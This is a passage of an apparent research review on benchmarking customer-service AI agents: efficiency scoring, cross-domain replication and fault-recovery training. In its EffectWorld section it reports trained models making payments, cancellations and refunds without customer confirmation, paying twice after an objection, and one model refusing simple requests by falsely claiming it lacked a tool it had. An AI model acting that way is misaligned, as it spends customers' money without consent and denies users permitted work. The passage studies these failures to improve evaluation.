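They then use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into ratings. It gives the probability that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂))

The values that fit the votes best are a = 0.1235 and b = 0.2448. If run 1 has four extra calls and run 2 has four extra turns, C₁ is 0.49 and C₂ is 0.98, so the model predicts that people prefer run 1 in 62% of comparisons. A successful run's score is e^(−C), so each extra call multiplies the score by e^(−0.1235) = 0.8838, and each extra turn multiplies it by e^(−0.2448) = 0.7829.

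An extra turn weighs about twice as much as an extra call (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.0 times). This ratio is better supported than the individual penalties, a and b, because the annotators chose the more efficient run but never said how much better it was. If they had chosen less consistently, both penalties would have been smaller and the same waste would have lowered the score less. A score of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that the customer got 61% of the benefit. The ranking of the models barely depends on this choice of scale, since replacing e^(−C) with 1/(1 + C) hardly changed it (correlation 0.99).

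Most of the votes came from one annotator, so the penalties may partly reflect that person's taste. Customers might also weigh the two kinds of effort differently, because they notice tool calls only as waiting time.

### What the score can't judge

Han and colleagues tested the penalties on the other 14 tasks, which are longer and include customers who make small talk. Annotators cast 80 votes and preferred one of the two runs in 75 of them:

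| Difference between the runs | Pairs | Score agreed with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| More than three extra turns | 41 | 41 (100%) |
| One to three extra turns | 12 | 7 (58.3%) |
| Extra calls only | 22 | 11 (50.0%) |
| All pairs | 75 | 59 (78.7%) |

When the two runs in a pair took different numbers of turns, the score agreed with the annotator 90.6% of the time, but only because of the pairs with large differences. On the other 34 pairs in the table, it agreed 18 times, about the rate expected by chance.

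The fitted penalties also predicted the votes no better than simpler rules did. Counting an extra call and an extra turn equally got 58 of the 75 pairs right, one fewer than the fitted score. Comparing turns first and using calls only to break ties got 60 right.

When two runs differed only in the number of calls, the annotator preferred the one with fewer calls 11 times and the one with more calls 11 times. A second annotator judged 23 such pairs and agreed with the first on 78% of them. That is much more than chance would produce, though less than for pairs with different numbers of turns, where the two agreed in all 17 cases checked. People can often tell wasteful calls from useful ones by reading the run, but the two can't be distinguished by the number of calls alone.

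In all 11 cases where the annotator preferred the run with more calls, the extra calls were mainly useful checks. For a sightseeing tour, the preferred run made 28 calls and the other made 20. Of the 28 calls, 18 compared travel times before the order of the stops was settled.

In another case, a customer who wanted a male, non-smoking driver changed the time of the trip. The five-call run lost this preference, while the ten-call run reapplied it to both bookings. The shorter run arguably should not have counted as a success. Some of the apparent disagreement about efficiency may therefore come from judges who passed incomplete work.

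Ranking agents by their number of calls is a poor way to find the efficient ones. Choosing the run with fewer extra calls matched the annotator's preference in only 28 of 71 pairs. The rule looks worse on this sample than it would on random pairs, because the sample by design includes runs that used more calls to save turns. But even when both runs took the same number of turns, the rule did no better than chance.

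The call expansion ratio in ToolBench-X has the same weakness. In CRM-Agent-Bench, Banerjee and colleagues found that the models that made the fewest and the most calls per task (2.09 and 7.68) were both among the three least successful. A company would learn more from counting turns and reading a sample of runs to see what the extra calls were for.

### Are efficiency rankings stable?

Han and colleagues ranked 24 models by their average score on the 14 test tasks. They left out models that reason before answering, because the score can't count hidden reasoning. The ranking also predates the strongest models of December 2026. These five models show what goes into it:

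| Model | Rank | Success rate | Average score (90% interval) | Average score of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.705 (0.57–0.83) | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5 | 73.8% | 0.628 (0.48–0.77) | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 88.1% | 0.606 (0.50–0.71) | 0.69 |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 10 | 78.6% | 0.590 (0.44–0.73) | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 76.2% | 0.443 (0.33–0.54) | 0.58 |

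The intervals of all neighboring models overlap, and GPT-5.5's interval overlaps with those of all models ranked above 14th, but not with those ranked 14th or lower. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally efficient. Every model attempted the same tasks, so comparing two models task by task could reveal smaller differences. Still, 14 tasks are too few for a precise ranking.

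The ranking also reflects success more than efficiency. Because failed runs score zero, the average score and the success rate on these tasks correlate at 0.96. The last column removes this effect by dividing the average score by the success rate. By that measure, Gemma 4 31B is the most efficient of the five models, although it completed the fewest tasks.

Han and colleagues present MiMo v2.5 Pro as the clearest sign that success and efficiency differ, because it had the highest success rate of all 24 models but ranked tenth on the efficiency score. However, that success rate covers all 58 tasks, while the efficiency score covers only 14. On those 14 tasks, MiMo tied for seventh by success rate, so most of its drop from first to tenth comes from the change of tasks.

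Gemini 3.5 Flash is a better example, since it completed slightly more of these tasks than Gemma 4 31B but scored much lower. However, it lost points mainly for making extra calls, and the score doesn't show whether those calls were unnecessary or were checks.

### From one domain to another

RideWay covers only one line of business, so it can't show whether an economical agent stays economical elsewhere. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this, with 323 tasks across three simulated products of the Chinese company Tencent: an online game, a music service and a meeting planner. For example, an agent may have to find every unavailable song among a user's favorites and add them to a playlist.

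E-Bench shows calls and turns by domain only in a chart, without the numbers needed to calculate a rank correlation, so there is little evidence on whether the models that use few calls and turns in one domain also do so in others.

The published numbers allow a different comparison, because Zheng and colleagues ran the same tasks twice, once with ordinary tool calls and once with an extra tool that lets the agent write short programs. One program can look up hundreds of songs but counts as a single call. These are the results for five of the twelve models on the 265 tasks that all of them could attempt. A turn here is one round of the agent loop, not a message to a customer.

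| Model | Success, ordinary calls | Calls | Turns | Success, with programs | Calls | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.8% | 60.4 | 12.5 | 75.3% | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| Grok-4.5 | 64.7% | 59.0 | 30.4 | 66.7% | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Muse-Spark-1.1 | 61.6% | 71.6 | 15.5 | 69.9% | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 44.0% | 45.4 | 10.3 | 59.1% | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.5% | 48.8 | 10.4 | 47.5% | 19.5 | 9.6 |

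Muse-Spark-1.1 went from making the most calls to the second fewest, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from the second fewest to the third most. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between the two settings, calculated from the published averages, is −0.17 for calls and 0.16 for turns. With so few models, neither correlation differs reliably from zero. But if adding one tool can reorder the models this much on the same tasks, their ranking by calls is unlikely to be a fixed property of the models.

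Dollar costs are much more stable. For the eleven models with published costs, the rank correlation between the two settings is 0.88, probably because the models' prices differ so much. An output token from GPT-5.5 costs about 50 times as much as one from Hy3, so moderate changes in behavior can't reverse their order.

However, even a cost ranking depends on what counts as success. In Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues rank GPT-6 Astra eighth of eighteen models by cost per successful attempt, but second by cost per task completed in all twenty attempts.

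The number of calls is also a poor predictor of the number of tokens used. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.5 both made about 60 calls per task, but Grok-4.5 took more than twice as many turns because it made fewer calls per turn. Agents reread the conversation every turn, so Grok-4.5 used 1.12 million tokens per task, compared with 0.44 million for the models that averaged at least four calls per turn.

### When more calls go with more success

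With ordinary calls, the models that made more calls in E-Bench also tended to complete more tasks. The correlations within individual domains range from 0.61 to 0.89. Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents that make few calls have often acted too early. This is plausible because the average task requires about 25 changes to the records, and an agent that checks only half of the songs will miss some of those changes. As in PlanBench-XL, failed runs that stop early may also lower some models' average call counts.

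Extra write calls, by contrast, can make a run fail. In one game task, the model Hy3 had to star a friend. It first set the star on the wrong side of the friendship record, then set the correct one without removing the first. The run passed seven of eight checks but failed because of the leftover change.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues found the opposite relationship between calls and success in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (October 2026), which tested ten models on 1,680 questions about a simulated shop. The answers are spread over five tables and three collections of text, including orders, reviews and customer inquiries. For example, to calculate the total revenue from a seller's best-reviewed products, the agent has to find the products in the reviews and then add up their orders.

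| Model | Correct answers | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 51.1% | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.8% | 7.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 49.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 35.8% | 9.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 25.5% | 11.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.6% | 12.8 |

Across all ten models, the more accurate ones tended to make fewer calls (rank correlation −0.70, again calculated from the published results). Gemma-4-31B is the main exception. Qwen3.6-Plus graded the answers, including its own, but it and GPT-5.4 still lead when a program checks whether each response contains the correct answer.

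The table lists calls to the language model, not to the shop's tools. The model first plans which sources to search, and the software carries out the plan. If a step goes wrong, for example because a search finds nothing, the model diagnoses the problem and rewrites that step, which takes more calls. A model that plans well rarely needs these repairs, so Choi and colleagues attribute the low counts of the best models to correct planning.

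This doesn't mean that the extra calls did harm, since weak models make more calls because more of their steps fail. When Choi and colleagues removed the repair step from a system running on GPT-oss-120B, its accuracy fell, and this was one of the two most damaging changes they tried. So repairs can help each model even though the models that need the most repairs are the least accurate.

The software around a model also affects accuracy and the number of calls. With the same model, GPT-oss-120B, a simple system that translates each question into one database query used 2 calls and answered 18.2% of the questions correctly. HetaRAG, a more elaborate system, used 25.2 calls and reached 29.3%, while the researchers' own system used 7.5 calls and reached 42.9%.

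None of these systems shows how much an agent gains by checking results that look correct. The repair step in the researchers' system starts only after a visible problem, such as an empty result or a total of zero, so a plausible but false price would go unchecked. To measure the benefit of such checks, researchers could use false values like RITE's, give the same model different numbers of chances to check, and count the calls it makes to check values that were already correct.

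## What a held-out domain can and cannot show

Results from one domain often fail to carry over to another, so researchers like to repeat a test in a held-out domain. The strength of that evidence depends on what they changed between the two tests.

### Three designs

Researchers use the word "held-out" for three designs that support different claims:

| Design | Example | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
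| New tasks in the same domain | Train on 937 retail tasks, test on 402 others | The result doesn't depend on the particular tasks |
| A new domain for untouched models | Rank the same fourteen models on retail and on insurance | A ranking or effect recurs in another business |
| A new domain for a model or method tuned elsewhere | Train on retail tasks, test on airline tasks | The benefit isn't tied to the business where it arose |

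New tasks in the same domain guard against a lucky or easy selection of tasks. RideWay's 14 separate tasks were meant to do this. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a program that extends τ²-Bench with harder tasks and a wider range of tool sequences. Models that had nearly solved the original tasks did worse on the new ones. Testing on new tasks in the same domain can't show how the models would do in another business.

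When researchers test models they haven't tuned, adding a second domain shows whether a ranking or an effect recurs, as in Thinkingbox's comparison of retail with insurance. The models' developers may still have trained them on similar tasks, and perhaps on more of them for some types of business than for others.

Testing a tuned model or method in a second domain can support the most ambitious claim, but only if nobody used that domain during development. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) built training conversations from the 50 public τ-bench airline tasks, then tested the model on the same tasks in new conversations. The paper calls this a "seen-task" setting, but a reader who sees only the airline score could easily mistake it for evidence about an unseen domain.

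### Recovery training on retail tasks

For *Bench2Robust*, the Amazon researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the small model that often gives up after a tool error, on 937 retail tasks with injected faults. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and training makes the behavior in its better attempts more likely. A completed task earned up to 1 point, with deductions for long conversations and repeated calls. A failed task could earn up to 0.3 points for correct steps. Training began with faults that a retry could fix, then added tasks that required a different tool, and finally tasks that no tool could complete.

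The untrained model rarely recovered from a fault, so its attempts contained few successes to learn from. The researchers therefore also used their written advice during training, a method they call Bayesian Tool Memory. These notes estimate how often a conversation still succeeds after each kind of fault in each tool. If s earlier conversations succeeded and f failed, the estimate is

(s + a) / (s + f + a + b)

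where a and b are starting values that prevent extreme estimates from few observations. With a = b = 1, six successes and two failures give 7/10, or 70%. The notes tell the agent to compare this figure with a similar estimate for switching tools.

The researchers then tested the model with faulty tools, with and without notes. In each row of this table, the notes describe the tools of the domain in that row:

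| Test | Tasks | Untrained | Trained on retail | Untrained, with notes | Trained, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, new tasks | 402 | 20.1% | 26.4% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Airline | 584 | 30.7% | 33.4% | 36.6% | 39.7% |
| BFCL (general tool calls) | 200 | 13.5% | 15.0% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| Telecom | 114 | 19.3% | 20.2% | 21.1% | 21.9% |

Without notes, training raised success by 6.3 points on new retail tasks but only 2.7 on airline and 1.5 on BFCL. The airline gain is about 16 tasks, the BFCL gain three and the telecom gain one. Chance could explain each of these, especially since the researchers trained the model only once. It could also explain why the airline gain is smaller than the retail gain, so the results don't show whether recovery skills transfer to other domains.

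When the trained model has notes, its lead over the untrained model without notes grows to 9.0 points on airline and 5.0 on BFCL. But the airline notes list the airline tools, their alternatives and their recovery estimates, so the method has information about a domain that is supposed to be new. It would be fairer to compare the models when both have notes. On airline, the notes alone add 5.9 points, and training adds another 3.1.

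By this comparison, training helps almost as much on airline tasks (3.1 points) as on new retail tasks (3.9 points). The model's recovery skills may therefore transfer fairly well, but someone has to write new notes for each domain. A company could reasonably do this because it knows its own tools, but the test then measures how well the model adapts with help rather than how well its skills transfer unaided.

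In the main retail tests, a program also updated the estimates in the notes after each conversation, based on whether the benchmark had counted the task as a success. On the full set of 1,339 retail tasks, updating raised the untrained model's success rate from 37.8% to 41.6%. A company has no benchmark to score its own conversations, so it might not get this part of the benefit.

### From a computer shop to other tests: Corecraft

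*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on tests that other groups built. Corecraft is a simulated support desk for an online seller of computer parts, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. The researchers, at Surge AI, trained GLM 4.6 on 1,000 support tasks. Experts had written a list of requirements for each task. A language model judged which requirements the agent's answer met, and the reward was the share it met.

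| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, new tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL, parallel calls | 91.0% | 95.5% |

The gain of 7.4 points on τ²-Bench retail shows transfer from one shop to another. The two shops have different tools, records and grading, but both handle orders, returns and refunds. Mehta and colleagues report no results for airline or telecom. If each version of the model attempted the 114 retail tasks once, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

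Toolathlon is better evidence of a broad effect. Its 108 tasks cover 32 applications and include managing servers and grading coursework. Only 11 involve e-commerce. The benchmark's own evaluation service ran the test three times. The average success rate rose by 6.8 points, and the number of tasks the agent completed in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. The agent also took more turns per task, 33.2 instead of 27.9.

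Mehta and colleagues credit the realism and variety of their tasks for the improvement, but they trained no comparison model on simpler tasks. Perhaps any similar amount of practice with tools would have helped. *Bench2Robust* includes such a comparison. Standard reinforcement learning without the notes left the success rate with faulty tools at 23.0%, compared with 23.2% before training.

### From an office to a shop: EffectWorld

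A higher success rate in a new domain can hide a dangerous change in behavior. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes small models trained as office assistants that manage email, calendars and to-do lists. Their simulated office, EffectWorld, labels each tool according to whether it computes something, reads records, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipient may already have read it. The agent must ask for confirmation before any irreversible call. A program replays each run and fails it if the agent didn't ask, even if the final records are correct.

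The models learned by imitating example runs (supervised fine-tuning). Afterward, Qwen3-4B completed 99–100% of new office tasks of the kinds it had practiced. Kovalenko and Redchych then gave it 547 tasks in an online shop with 17 unfamiliar tools. Its success rate was 82.6%, up from 74.4% before training, but it also made 24 payments, cancellations or refunds without confirmation, up from 7.

The untrained model completed 75% of the 28 purchase tasks, while two trained versions completed only 21–39%, largely because they paid without asking. When the customer objected to the wording of the answer, the agent paid a second time. The success rate for changing a delivery address also fell, from 88% to 38–45%, because the agent no longer read the order first.

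The model seems to have learned to ask before using particular office tools, not before irreversible actions in general. It had never seen the labels, so Kovalenko and Redchych tried adding them to the tool descriptions. They also tried examples in which the agent should decline a request. The following table compares the results on harder office tasks, which include unfamiliar requests and irrelevant tools, with those in the shop:

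| Training examples | Harder office tasks | Shop tasks | Unconfirmed irreversible calls in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Standard | 81.5% | 82.6% | 24 |
| With effect labels and varied tool names | 81.2% | 83.9% | 19 |
| With requests whose tool is missing | 83.7% | 77.9% | 42 |
| With requests that no available tool fits | 83.0% | 73.9% | 64 |

Both kinds of declining examples improved results on the office tasks, but they produced the two trained models in the table that did worst in the shop. Testing on new tasks in the original domain can therefore lead to the opposite choice from testing in a new domain.

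The shop test could also miss a serious fault. An earlier version, trained partly on unfiltered public examples, completed 99.4% of the ordinary office tasks and 79.0% of the shop tasks, better than the untrained model in both domains. But the public examples had also trained it to refuse. On BFCL, it answered 374 of 400 simple requests without calling a tool, usually replying that it had no access to the tool it had just received.

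Kovalenko and Redchych added the effect labels partly because their first models had skipped confirmations in the shop. From then on, the shop was partly a development domain, so an independent test of the labels would need a third business.

Three other small models also made more unconfirmed calls in the shop after training. The count rose from 1–2 per model to 6–45. This increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models completed at most 14% of the shop tasks before training and so may have rarely reached a payment.

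Learning by imitation may be part of the problem. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on address look-ups and calculations, then tested it on medical registration. The version trained with supervised fine-tuning was markedly less accurate in the new domain, while the version trained with reinforcement learning held up better. The new domain had different requests and tools but kept the same sequence of searching, selecting and confirming. When the researchers reversed the order in which tools depended on each other, both versions did much worse. A held-out domain can therefore still be an easy test if its tasks follow a familiar sequence.

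### Sending hard cases to a more careful workflow

Researchers can also develop a method in one domain and test it in another without training a model. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) adds a router to τ²-Bench agents. The router labels the conversation simple or complex after each customer message. Once a conversation is labeled complex, the agent must reconsider every write call before making it, for example to check that a cancellation won't block a later exchange.

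They ran each task four times and counted it as passed if at least three runs succeeded. They also used a language model to pick out tasks with conflicts, such as several write calls or a customer who changes the request. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it:

| Domain and agent (simulated customer) | All tasks | Tasks with conflicts | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
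| Retail, Gemini 3.5 (Gemini 2.5) | 67 → 74 of 114 | 37 → 45 of 61 | 30 → 29 of 53 |
| Retail, ChatGPT 5.5 (Gemini 2.5) | 96 → 89 of 114 | 48 → 53 of 61 | 48 → 36 of 53 |
| Retail, Gemini 3.5 (Gemini 3.5) | 89 → 93 of 114 | 41 → 45 of 61 | 48 → 48 of 53 |
| Airline, Gemini 3.5 (Gemini 2.5) | 34 → 39 of 50 | 9 → 13 of 20 | 25 → 26 of 30 |
| Airline, ChatGPT 5.5 (Gemini 2.5) | 37 → 42 of 50 | 11 → 13 of 20 | 26 → 29 of 30 |

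Chen, Liu and Yu suggest that routine tasks dilute the benefit in the full retail results. Dilution can shrink a gain but can't turn it into a loss. With ChatGPT 5.5, the agent passed 12 fewer routine retail tasks, which the method isn't supposed to affect, so something else must have changed.

The router's instructions changed between the retail and airline tests, so the apparently successful airline results are not a direct replication. In retail, the instructions were to choose "complex" when unsure. For the airline, they were to choose "simple" when in doubt, and they listed typical airline requests that the agent will probably refuse. With Gemini 3.5 as the agent and Gemini 2.5 as the customer, the router sent 29 of the 244 retail runs with conflicts to the careful workflow, compared with all 80 of the airline runs with conflicts. The airline test therefore suggests that people can adapt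 the approach to a second business, but it doesn't show that a router tuned on retail works elsewhere unchanged.

### How little one domain proves

Even a perfectly independent new domain would prove little by itself, because one model's lead over another can vary widely between domains. In Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 ranged from 12 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on consulting to 18 points behind on booking, and its lead had a standard deviation of about 11 points across domains. Even if the standard deviation were only 8 points, a model that leads by 5 points on average could still fall behind in a single new domain.

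Each model attempts 114 tasks in the new domain and completes about 60% of them. Chance alone then gives each success rate a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 114) = 0.046

or 4.6 points. For the difference between two independent success rates, it is 4.6 × √2 = 6.5 points. Adding the variation between domains gives

√(8² + 6.5²) = 10.3 points

The expected lead of 5 points is 0.49 of these standard deviations above zero, so if the results are normally distributed, A would lead 69% of the time.

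If the two models were equally good on average, A would still come out ahead half the time. Seeing A ahead is only about 1.4 times as likely with an average lead of 5 points as with no lead, so it is weak evidence that A is better on average. More tasks in the same domain would hardly help. Even with unlimited tasks, a 5-point average lead would put A ahead only 73% of the time, because B is better in the other 27% of domains.

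With three new domains, the standard deviation of the average lead shrinks to 10.3/√3, or 5.9 points:

| Result in three new domains | Chance |
|---|---|
| A leads on average | 80% |
| A leads in at least two | 77% |
| A leads in all three | 32% |

Even if A has a real lead on average, it will therefore usually fail to lead in at least one of the three domains. Researchers would need about twelve domains to have a 95% chance of seeing A lead on average.

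How consistently one model leads another depends on the kind of test. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) examined more than 1,000 pairs of models on ten benchmarks for text, images, audio and other data. In a substantial share of pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one check of whether its lead was consistent. Rankings were fairly stable on two language-model benchmarks but often reversed on tabular data. Customer service seems to fall between the two, judging by the large reversals among the best models in Thinkingbox.

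### What the two domains share

The calculation also assumes that the new domain differs from the old one only by chance. But the two tests usually share several parts, and a flaw in a shared part can produce the same misleading result in both.

| Shared part | What the replication leaves untested |
|---|---|
| Test software | Whether the result depends on response limits, automatic retries or the grading |
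| Simulated customer | Whether the agent can handle other customers, especially real people |
| Fault program | Whether the agent copes with faults that last longer, look different or follow a completed write call |
| Researchers | Whether a group with different methods and interests would get the same result |
| Public tasks and training data | Whether the model can handle tasks that it has never seen |

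Changing the model that plays the customer can change an agent's score by more than the effect under study. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on retail tasks and varied only the customer model. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 points between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 as the customer. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), one GPT-5.5 agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulated customer. Both differences are larger than the 6.3 points that retail training added in *Bench2Robust*, where Qwen3-235B played the customer in every domain.

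Researchers can't detect an unrealistic simulated customer from the agent's score alone. In *UserProxyBench*, the simulated customers' most common mistake was revealing information too early, which changed the agent's success rate by only 4.3 points on average. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start than people did and objected less when something went wrong. In EffectWorld, the scripted customer even approves proposals that concern the wrong item.

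When two domains share a fault program, the same bad habit can raise an agent's scores in both. An agent that learned to retry every failed refund would look better on *Bench2Robust*'s retail and airline tasks, but with real software it might issue the same refund twice.

*AgentRobustBench* (2026) held out faults instead of a domain. One of its models was trained without failures in the tools' replies, then tested with them. The model's accuracy was 64.3% with working tools. It fell by 17.1 points with server errors, 5.0 with malformed replies and 19.1 with changed tool formats. Researchers could hold out both faults and a domain in the same test.

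A held-out test's independence also depends on who built it and which tasks it uses. Kovalenko and Redchych built both the office and the shop, and deliberately gave them the same kinds of effects. Of the four tests of tuning, Corecraft's Toolathlon result is the most independent, because another group wrote the tasks and ran the evaluation. The τ-bench tasks have been public since 2024, so model developers may have trained on them. Any errors in their answer keys also affect every experiment that reuses the tasks.

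### What a replication does well

A new domain can refute a general claim much more easily than it can establish one. One clear failure is enough to refute the claim that a method helps everywhere. The failure has to exceed chance, which for two independent sets of 114 attempts means a loss of about 13 points. EffectWorld's shop provided a counterexample, because a model that almost always asked for confirmation in the office often spent a customer's money without asking.

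When the domains share the test software, the scripted customer and the fault program, researchers can attribute a reversed result to the change of domain with some confidence. In EffectWorld, the two kinds of declining examples helped in the office and did harm in the shop under the same grading and scripted customer. This is good evidence that the benefit was specific to office work.

A replication can also show that an effect has the same direction elsewhere. In *Bench2Robust*, training on retail slightly raised success on airline, BFCL and telecom. If training had no effect and the three results were independent, all three would rise by chance about one time in eight. This modestly supports the claim that the training helps beyond retail, but no single gain is convincing and the size of the benefit remains unclear.

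### A stronger design

A stronger test would spread its tasks over more businesses. Under the same assumptions as before, 360 tasks per model give the following chances that the model with the real average lead comes out ahead:

| Division of the 360 tasks | Chance |
|---|---|
| 360 tasks in one domain | 72% |
| 120 tasks in each of three domains | 80% |
| 30 tasks in each of twelve domains | 88% |

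A new domain takes more work to build than a new task, since it needs its own tools, records and policy. Several research groups could share the work by contributing one domain each. People outside the team that developed the method should choose the businesses, write the tasks and keep them private. Before seeing any of the tasks, the team should fix its model and instructions and state what result it expects.

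In each domain, the researchers should use at least two simulated customers and, when testing recovery, at least two fault programs, to see whether the effect depends on either. They should also replace the simulated customer with real people in a sample of conversations.

A test of training should compare the trained and untrained models, each with and without notes about the new domain. It should also include a model that received the same amount of ordinary practice with tools, and several training runs of each kind, since a single good result may be luck. The margin of error should reflect how much the gain varies between domains, because even thousands of conversations in one shop are evidence about only that shop. Researchers should also report unconfirmed and repeated write calls separately, so that readers can see any increase in payments that no customer approved, even if the success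 rate rises.
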